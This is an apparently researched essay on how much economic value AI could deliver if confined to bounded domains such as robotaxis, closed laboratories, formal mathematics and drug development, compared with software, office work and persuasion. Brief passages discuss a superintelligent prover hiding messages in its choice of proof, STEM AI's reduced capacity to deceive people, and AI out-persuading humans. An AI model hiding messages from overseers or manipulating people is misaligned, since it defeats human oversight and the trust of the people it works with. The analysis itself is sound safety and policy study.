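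Driverless cars have changed the human work more than they have eliminated it. Remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in that quarter, about four times for every 100 rides. Other staff charge and maintain the cars at depots. Removing the driver saves a wage, but the company must pay for the sensors, the depots, the remote staff and the miles driven without passengers. The ride counts alone don't show whether a driverless trip costs less overall.

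### The safety record

The most useful independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even scrapes that a human driver would never mention, so the study counts only crashes that an ordinary person would probably report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

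The gap varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The researchers had to judge each case, and they treated a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene, for example, as unlikely to reach the police. The service was small, and its cars drove roughly one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same places.

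Waymo's own analysis covers the full 271.3 million miles and gives larger reductions, with 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Other researchers can download the crash reports Waymo uses and check its method. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people never report. The result still depends heavily on that rate, which the company puts at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

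Both comparisons leave the risk of fatal crashes uncertain. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over Waymo's whole distance. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. Their record there doesn't show how they would perform on a snowy mountain pass.

Problems with Waymo's cars in 2026 showed the limits of the declared area. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after its cars drove into flooded roads. In a later recall, Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars sometimes failing to recognise the zone or giving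 priority to avoiding another hazard. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as Waymo's sixth recall, and an earlier one concerned stopped school buses.

Any list of driving hazards would have included floods and roadworks, and Waymo's cars were already passing construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The cars failed to recognise a known hazard, so an audited list would not have been enough without sensors and monitors that reliably detect everything on it. The declared area did help Waymo respond, because it could remove freeways from the service for more than two months while its city routes continued.

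### Widening the engineered settings

People who favour a domain restriction can reply to critics that today's boundaries are temporary, because engineers can build more settings that suit machines, as they did with factories. Waymo's service suggests that a boundary can move quickly once a system works. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Its Nashville service had opened that April with about 60 square miles.

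Waymo still has to pay for each extension of its service. It also first needed approval from California's regulator, which in August allowed it to expand to 18 counties. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the fleet will grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000, and that Waymo has borrowed $5 billion for expansion. The loan works out to about $310,000 for each of the 16,000 extra cars. This is only a rough guide to the cost, since the money also has to pay for growth overseas and Waymo may raise more.

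Hubbard found that the cars needed remote help at a steady rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. Bloomberg's figures put about 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car drove roughly 170 miles a day. If 20,000 cars drove as far and needed help as often, remote staff would handle about 17,000 stops a day. That is less than one stop per car, which is far less work than a driver's shift, but the total grows with the fleet.

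A domain can be widened by improving the machine or by controlling more of its surroundings, and only the second keeps it bounded in the stricter sense. Waymo mostly improves the car and leaves the street as it is. Each new city brings pedestrians, weather and roadworks that nobody controls, so the service still passes only the wide test. To meet the middle test, a city would have to give the cars separate lanes and pay for barriers, crossings and signals on every road it added, and people would lose some of their use of those streets.

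Chip factories are the extreme example of changing the surroundings to suit machines. Their builders filter the air, control vibration and move silicon wafers in sealed pods along overhead tracks, so conditions rarely change unexpectedly. Engineers still design the processes, and technicians still repair the equipment. A leading-edge plant costs more than $10 billion, which its owners recover by selling huge numbers of valuable chips. A workshop that makes fifty different parts to order could not justify even a small fraction of that effort. McElheran and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system that inspects products for defects is expensive to train, so it pays best in plants that can spread the cost over many units.

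Wider use of AI in power systems depends more on data than on construction. An AI controller needs measurements from thousands of substations, batteries and heaters, and the IEA lists fragmented data, privacy concerns and equipment without digital connections among the obstacles. Only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that make the data open. Removing these obstacles costs little compared with a new power station, but many separate companies have to pay before anyone can use the combined data.

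Proving that a system is safe adds to its cost, and most of the gains measured so far came without such proof. None of the factory studies, cooling trials or taxi figures above involved a gatekeeper. Dalrymple's call for proposals set a stretch goal that an operator would be using such a system by 2028. ARIA has since cancelled the part of his programme that would have given £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning tools, and has repurposed the strand on applications. If proofs remain expensive, operators would probably pay for them first in grids and chemical plants, where a single accident can cost more than the proof, and keep ordinary automation behind safety fences in smaller factories.

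## What automated science can deliver inside a closed laboratory

Automated laboratories are the last of the usual candidates for a bounded domain. A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, lists chemical synthesis, catalysts and protein engineering among the uses of these laboratories. Engineers can seal and instrument them much like chip factories. But a laboratory is supposed to find something new rather than make a product people have already chosen, and only part of that work happens at the bench.

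### Which steps of research people can bound

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. Somebody must first decide that this problem is worth funding over a better battery. That choice is open-ended, and so is forming a hypothesis if the AI may propose any mechanism. The hypothesis step becomes bounded once people fix the options, for example by allowing changes at only 20 positions in one known enzyme. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, that still leaves about 10²⁶ variants, far more than people could ever test.

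In developing an enzyme that breaks down plastic, the steps best suited to a closed laboratory are designing and running the experiments. Robots use approved ingredients, sensors record what happens, and a gatekeeper can refuse any reaction that isn't on an approved list. Checking the result is bounded when an instrument can measure success, such as by weighing the plastic left after a day, but it is harder when the claim is that a substance is new to science. Scaling up takes more research to find a production process, which the company can bound once it is settled. Approval and adoption can't be completed inside the laboratory because they depend on regulators, customers and the places where people will use the enzyme.

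The review also notes that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to want a gatekeeper.

### Predictions and proofs

Some research needs no laboratory, which makes it easier to confine. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor takes in the sequence and returns the positions of the atoms, which experimenters can check by measuring a real protein. The best-known predictor is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, says AlphaFold achieves near-experimental accuracy for many well-studied parts of proteins. DeepMind commissioned the forecast, but the judgement is widely held, and AlphaFold's principal developers shared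 the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Confining AlphaFold sacrifices almost none of its value, because it only needs to predict protein structures. One malaria researcher said his team had struggled for years to see how a particular protein worked, until they combined their own model with AlphaFold's prediction. Epoch AI cautions that such accounts don't show how much time AlphaFold saves on average. AlphaFold's accuracy also doesn't extend to every related problem. When Epoch AI wrote its forecast, structure predictors still struggled with proteins that have no fixed shape and struggled to predict whether two arbitrary proteins would bind. On one test of small molecules, they barely beat chance. AlphaFold could learn from a large public collection of measured structures, and few other biological questions have data of that quality.

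Machine-checked mathematics is the most fully bounded kind of research. A mathematician writes a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, an AI searches for a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Unlike a safety proof about a factory, a theorem needs no model of the physical world, so people have to trust only the checker and the formal statement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts mathematics with biology, where progress has to wait for experiments.

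Most theorems have many valid proofs, so a superintelligent solver could in principle hide a message in its choice of proof. If people need to know only that the theorem is true, the operator can delete the proof as soon as the checker accepts it, a remedy that a mask factory lacks. But then people can't learn from the argument, which is the main reason many mathematicians want a proof.

People still have to choose the theorems and write the definitions. Epoch AI expects formal proofs to become more common, because readers could not otherwise keep up with the many AI results with subtle errors. It also expects new results to take years to reach applied research. Proofs about software are an exception, because a company can use a verified cryptographic library immediately. The economic value of new results is hard to estimate, since the usual studies count the GDP contribution of jobs in computing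 and data analysis, which mostly use old mathematics.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how the checking step can fail. Its software proposed recipes, drawn from the scientific literature, for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software compared each product's X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target. When a recipe failed, the software chose another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that the laboratory made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

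Leeman, Liu and colleagues, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated reading of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but elements can share positions. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a human could analyse the samples better, but that his aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

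In January 2026 *Nature* published the team's *Author Correction*. The researchers had re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They had also removed a compound that was in the training data by mistake. If that compound is also removed from the list of targets, the success rate falls to 63%. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

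The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab often made the materials it targeted, but gives up the claim that it discovered new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, accordingly treats the project as evidence that the components work together and doesn't count its materials as new.

The mistakes were scientific rather than physical, which matters for a domain restriction. A safety check only has to confirm that the ingredients, temperatures and products stay within approved limits, and the robots could have passed it even if their software had misidentified every crystal. Judging whether a material is new requires knowledge of the whole literature and of what the calculations left out. Keeping a closed laboratory safe may therefore be much easier than ensuring that its findings are correct.

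### Laboratories run by language models

By 2026 developers had connected general language models to laboratory robots. OpenAI worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the experiments, Ginkgo's robots mixed and incubated the ingredients, and GPT-5 interpreted the measurements and designed the next round. The companies' preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40% lower cost per gram and 27% more protein per litre than the best previous method.

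The higher yield explains only part of the saving. At the same cost per litre of mixture, 27% more protein would have cut the cost per gram by about 21%. For the full 40% cut, the mixture must also have become about 24% cheaper per litre. R&D World puts the final cost at $422 per gram, which implies a starting point of about $700. The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or roughly 200 a day, with little human intervention.

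The companies measured their own success, and they chose a problem well suited to a closed laboratory. They worked with one standard test protein, which glows, so an instrument can read the yield directly. The ingredients were known and the goal was a single number. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the results as measurable but the limitations as significant. The same loop would be much harder to run for a protein whose value depends on its effect on patients.

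When the problem is more open, people have remained in charge. In a case study from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), immunologists gave GPT-5 Pro their unpublished data on immune cells. It predicted that briefly exposing the cells to a compound that interferes with sugar metabolism would make them better at killing cancer cells, and the laboratory results agreed. The immunologists wrote that they had missed key insights despite their expertise. This is one success, chosen for publication, so it can't show how often such predictions hold. The autonomy limit would allow this kind of work because people judged the idea and ran the experiments, but a capability limit on all powerful AI would forbid it.

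AI is still unreliable at routine planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI can design pieces of DNA and write protocols for copying them, a standard skill in biology. At its most thorough setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had pass rates between 27% and 43%. Each attempt at a protocol cost about $2 and typically took eight minutes. A laboratory could therefore generate ten protocols for about $20, but it would need to use time and materials to test which ones worked.

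The largest public programme in this area is the US government's Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Its focus areas include autonomous laboratories as well as less confined aims, such as expanding the power grid and discovering quantum algorithms (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*). More than 15 agencies were participating by July 2026 (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026), and the first-year total had reached 297 projects by October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

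These figures measure money and activity and do not yet show that science has become more productive. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the reports are right, part of any gain would replace research those funds would otherwise have supported.

### The tasks in a medical scientist's job

The experiments cover only a few of the things scientists do. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) uses O*NET, a US survey of occupations, to list 14 tasks of medical scientists in order of importance. Erdil and Barnett judged whether an AI could do each task with abstract reasoning alone, which includes writing, coding and mathematics. The table shortens their list and adds a judgement of whether each task could take place in a closed laboratory, based on the middle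 definition of bounded work.

| Importance | Task | Reasoning alone? | Closed laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures for toxic materials | No | Yes |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and microbes | No | Partly, on cells and tissue |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No | Yes |
| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes | Partly, for manufacturing |
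| 78 | Develop methods and instruments, and present findings | No | Partly |
| 78 | Teach medical and laboratory procedures | Yes | No |
| 77 | Study human and animal health | No | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes | No |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes | No |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No | Partly |
| 70 | Use laboratory equipment | No | Yes |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry | Yes | No |
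| 60 | Advise doctors and researchers | Yes | No |

Erdil and Barnett classed six of the 14 tasks, but only one of the top five, as requiring reasoning alone. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the share only slightly, from 43% to 40%. They call their labels guesses, but a language model's labels for 12 research occupations were similar, also showing much physical work and complex computer use. They conclude that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research.

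The bounded tasks are mostly different from the reasoning tasks. All three tasks that fit entirely in a closed laboratory need more than reasoning, and five of the six reasoning tasks involve persuading, teaching or advising people. If AI were restricted to bounded domains, it would do much of the bench work, and people, perhaps with supervised assistants, would do most of the writing and advising.

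The 2026 results support Erdil and Barnett's description of a scientist's whole job better than the order in which they expected its tasks to be automated. GPT-5 operated equipment and analysed samples, tasks they had said require more than abstract reasoning, because Ginkgo had already built robots that could carry out its instructions. In the cloning results, however, a newer model still failed most attempts at ordinary laboratory planning. Both results are consistent with AI taking over a narrow cycle of experiments long before it can replace the scientist who decides the purpose of those experiments.

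### STEM AI and Scientist AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to confine advanced AI to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on technical problems in a sealed environment, and use tools for inspecting its internal workings to ensure that it considers nothing outside that environment. The model would have no detailed understanding of people, which would make it much worse at deceiving them.

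Hubinger doubts that confining STEM AI to technical problems would be enough for safety, because the model could still design another model that considers everything else. He also asks whether a leading team could build the system without losing its lead (training competitiveness) and whether the finished system would do what people want from advanced AI (performance competitiveness). He thinks performance competitiveness may be one of the biggest obstacles, since confinement to technical problems could massively limit how people use the system.

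But Hubinger also gives the strongest case that bounded domains hold a large share of AI's value. He argues that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could bring economic gains that "easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". This is a possibility, not an estimate, and drug discoveries in particular have to go through many more steps after the laboratory before anyone benefits. STEM AI also couldn't help researchers align later systems with human values, because that work requires a model of humans. Hubinger warns that STEM AI might speed up the development of dangerous AI without speeding up work on controlling it.

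The evidence since 2020 is mixed on whether training STEM AI can compete with training general models. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can lead its field when it has enough good data. GPT-5, however, is a general model trained on the kind of human writing that STEM AI would exclude. If general models keep outperforming narrow ones at planning and interpreting experiments, developers who give them up will fall behind even in science.

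Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities but could not act by itself. It would have broad knowledge, so it could study human behaviour as well as chemistry. It would propose several theories that explain the data and suggest experiments to distinguish between them. Another copy of the system would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and people would perform or simulate the rest and add the results to the data.

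The system would rank experiments by expected information gain, the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If both theories predict a positive result half the time, the experiment provides no information. If one theory predicts a positive result 90% of the time and the other 10%, the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. To learn to estimate this gain, the system would invent an experiment, pick a theory, and simulate the result that the theory implies. Millions of simulated trials could train it to choose informative experiments before anyone ran one in the laboratory.

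Such a system would still need people to run the experiments, 200 a day at the pace of the GPT-5 project. Robots could run them instead, but the combined system would then come close to the design that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. They explain that feeding the AI's outputs and new observations back into its next query would turn it into an agent, and a self-driving laboratory feeds back each round of results in much the same way. For a specialised field, they suggest training a narrow system only on the relevant science. Its laboratory could run automatically with a guardrail on every action, but the system would lack ideas from other fields.

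### How much a faster laboratory changes medicine

In medicine, much of the delay comes after the laboratory work is done. In its forecast, Epoch AI estimates that a new drug typically takes eight years to pass through trials and approval. It concludes that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in trials, so new candidates developed with AI are unlikely to reach patients by then under current rules.

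The time AI could save depends on how much work remains before the trials. If a company needs four years to find a drug candidate for a well-understood target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) and AI halves that time, the total falls from 12 years to ten. New targets take far longer. One study that Epoch AI cites found a median of 28 years between the start of research and the first clinical trials. Halving that period would cut the total from 36 years to 22, but a faster laboratory might achieve much less if researchers spent many of those years waiting for money or for ideas from other fields.

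Clinical trials account for about half of the drug industry's research spending, so even free laboratory work couldn't save more than the other half. Better drug candidates would help more. Drugs fail about half the time in each of three trial phases, so a company has to start trials of eight drugs, on average, to get one approved. If a better laboratory raised the success rate in each phase to 70%, the company would need to start only about three.

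| Trials needed per approved drug | At 50% success | At 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Phase 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Phase 3 | 2 | 1.4 |

Spending on trials per approved drug would fall by 29% to 64%, depending on how costs divide between the phases. The saving would probably be near the lower end, because phase 3 trials are the largest. That would still be about 15% of all research spending, and the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the 70% rate is an assumption. Epoch AI found that AI could predict a drug's efficacy or toxicity better than chance in some studies, usually for a narrow class of molecules and after much expert preparation.

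A clinical trial can't be run in a closed laboratory, however precise its protocol, because patients have other illnesses, take other medicines and sometimes stop taking the drug, and some harms appear only after years. Regulators also have to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and that question has no single correct answer.

Manufacturing is easier to bound once regulators have approved the product, but the value of cheaper production varies widely with the size of the dose. At $422 per gram, the protein in a 100-microgram vaccine dose would cost about four cents, so a further 40% saving would hardly affect the vaccine's price. The protein in a half-gram dose of another treatment would cost $211, and the reduction from $700 per gram would have saved about $140 a dose. These are only illustrations, because the test protein isn't a medicine, and a real medicine would also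 need purification and safety testing.

Regulatory changes could shorten the wait for new medicines more than faster robots could. Epoch AI points to mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update each year without repeating the whole approval process. If regulators approved other production methods in the same way, a closed laboratory could make new versions of a medicine without waiting eight years for each one. Someone would first have to show in ordinary human trials that the method was safe enough to be approved this way.

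## What AI is worth in software, office work and persuasion

Epoch AI estimates that total spending on labour in the United States is about 20 times spending on research labour, and expects AI developers to earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by assisting scientists. Most of these office tasks, most software work and nearly all selling fall outside the middle definition of a bounded domain. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much AI is worth in this work and how much of that value would remain if people had to supervise it.

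### Where the money goes now

The revenue of the largest developers is the easiest measure to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in late 2026 and so had to publish its accounts. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

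OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from leaks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites press reports of an investor presentation that put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, about 50% more than in the second quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, unnamed sources put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own target. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported a figure of nearly $70 billion in late September, also from unnamed sources. The $50 billion figure fits better with third-quarter revenue, which works out to $40 billion a year.

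| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion, end of October | About $50 billion, end of November |
| Where the figures come from | Company filing | Press reports and unnamed sources |

The two companies together are earning about $130 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. That overstates their value added, because they buy most of their computing power from other companies. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

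Neither company publishes a full breakdown of revenue by use. Most of Anthropic's comes from businesses that pay for each token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Before the filing, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share at roughly 80% and called the programming tool Claude Code the main cause of the company's growth. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 高付费客户超 1.19 万家，净收入留存率达 900%*, enterprise users without Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of spenders who had it spent about 20 times as much.

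Coding is probably the largest paid use across the industry too. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies hold 70% of that market. The $34 billion total is a rough market estimate, but it is about as much as Anthropic earned from all uses in the first nine months of the year.

OpenAI relies more on consumers. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of nearly 1.2 billion. OpenAI says that advertising in ChatGPT, which it started in 2026, brings in $3 billion a year. That is about 6% of the company's annualised revenue.

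### Why revenue is a poor guide to value

Some of this spending may not last. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that huge customers such as Meta and Microsoft now push their staff towards the companies' own tools. It adds that many companies set limits after a short craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which employees used as many tokens as they could. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* leaves open whether demand for its products is nearing saturation.

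Revenue from AI tools can also be far below what they are worth to customers. Inc. Russia reports that Jellyfish, which sells software for managing developers, found that its clients' spending on coding agents had risen tenfold during 2026 but was still only about 2% of their development costs. At that level of spending, a company breaks even if its agents make development about 2% cheaper. Inc. Russia also reports that most Fortune 500 companies don't yet see a marked effect.

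The gap between AI's benefit and its revenue is probably larger for consumers, since more than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would accept to go without generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that Americans got about $97 billion of benefit from it in 2024 beyond what they paid. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned well under $10 billion worldwide that year. People find such questions hard to answer accurately, but even a much smaller benefit would exceed the revenue.

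### What people use the systems for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both studied their users' conversations, using software to sort them so that researchers don't have to read them. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa and colleagues, 2025) matched millions of Claude conversations to the tasks in O*NET. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, accounted for 37% of the conversations. In 57% of conversations, the user worked with Claude, for instance by revising a draft together or asking it to explain something, and in the other 43% the user mainly handed the task over.

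Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of these companies' traffic followed the pattern of handing over a whole task. Anthropic sees the request and the reply but not what the company does next, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone checked the result. A programme that drafts 500 product descriptions for an editor looks much the same to Anthropic as one that publishes them directly.

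*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer use based on OpenAI's own data, found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only about 4% of messages were about programming. Writing was the most common use at work, and people more often asked ChatGPT to improve their own text than to write something new.

These studies count messages or conversations rather than spending. One programmer running agents all day may bring in more revenue than a thousand people asking for recipes, so coding can account for most spending and still be a small part of ChatGPT's traffic. The OpenAI study also leaves out the company's business customers. Both studies are more than a year old and predate most of the growth in agents that work for hours on one task, so they probably understate how much people now delegate.

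### Whether more code becomes more software

The most dramatic output figures come from Anthropic's own engineering. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Since April, the company's internal Claude usage, valued at customer prices, has exceeded what it pays its staff, excluding shares. But that valuation measures what Anthropic could have charged for the usage, not the value of what staff produced with it. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus never defines a contribution and that no outsider has verified the figures, which also serve as advertising for an Anthropic product.

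*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides a much better test. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, across three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a synchronous agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an asynchronous agent works on a task unattended. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the week of adoption might have been using AI privately.

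They then measured output at each stage of production. Developers save their changes in small bundles called commits, submit them for colleagues to review as pull requests, and eventually publish a release that other people can install. The effects of using all three generations shrank at almost every step:

| Stage | Increase after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 16-fold |
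| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Adopters might have started using AI when they were about to begin a big project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. They could also compare their autocomplete estimates with an earlier field experiment. Selection still can't be ruled out for newer agents, because there are fewer such experiments and their results conflict. One randomised trial in 2025 found that agents made experienced developers 19% slower, while other studies of agents found gains of 35–40%.

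The researchers explain the shrinkage by people's work further down the line, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input replaces another, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code is a very poor replacement for a reviewer. Suppose, as a simplified version of their model, that one human step follows the writing of code and that the two have equal weight:

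releases = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code gives 24% more releases, and unlimited code would raise that increase only to 26%. In this example nearly all the available gain has already been achieved, and more would require AI to take over part of the reviewing.

The extra software has not yet attracted many users either. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. More of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The counts also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account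 for much of the value.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found an even smaller gain. It used a program trained to recognise AI-written code to examine over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly online code contributions by 3.6%. The data set appeared in January 2026, so it provides little evidence about the newest agents. The 3.6% figure is also an average over everyone, including those who barely use the tools, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who adopt them.

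### Office work and profits

Some of the strongest evidence of AI's value outside programming comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied over 5,000 support staff whose company gradually gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, which cut the labour per problem by about 13%. The least experienced staff gained the most. A person still sent every reply, so the results apply to supervised AI.

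Saving time on one task often doesn't change the rest of the job. Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant to a random half of more than 7,000 office workers at dozens of companies. Those who received it spent less time on email but about the same amount in meetings, which one person can't shorten alone. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved about 3% of working time on average, with no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. Both studies looked at chatbots and assistants from 2023 and 2024, and agents that carry out whole procedures may do better.

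Large companies have adopted such agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and agents may be useful even if they don't raise profits. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to lower their premiums, passing the gain to customers.

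Overall, the studies show much smaller realised gains than the spending and the coding figures suggest. They still support the objection in one important respect, because these tools have spread to a billion people and most large companies within four years with little new equipment, while a plant has to install sensors and robots before AI can do much there.

### How large persuasion is

Persuasion is the least bounded kind of work, and estimates of its size depend on what one includes. Advertising is the narrowest measure. WPP Media, a company that buys advertising space for clients, put world advertising revenue at about $1.1 trillion in 2025, or around 1% of world output. ChatGPT's $3 billion is less than 0.3% of that advertising revenue.

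The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer used a much wider measure in *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (1995). They judged how much of the work in American occupations consists of changing people's minds, ranging from all of a lawyer's work to none of the work in some other jobs. By this measure, persuasion made up about a quarter of national income. Gerry Antioch, an economist at the Australian Treasury, repeated the exercise in 2013 and got 30%.

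These figures don't show how large a market bounded AI would miss, though critics of domain restriction could cite them as proof that it is enormous. The weights are guesses, and much of the persuasion counted is a teacher explaining fractions or a manager settling a dispute, where the person's relationship with the listener matters as much as the words. The total also overlaps with other estimates, because a lawyer's persuasion is already part of the value of legal services. The figure of a quarter of GDP covers what people earn by persuading and doesn't measure how much AI could add.

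AI can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI outperformed champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is stronger evidence than most persuasion research offers, because giving money is a sacrifice and most studies rely on people saying they have changed their minds.

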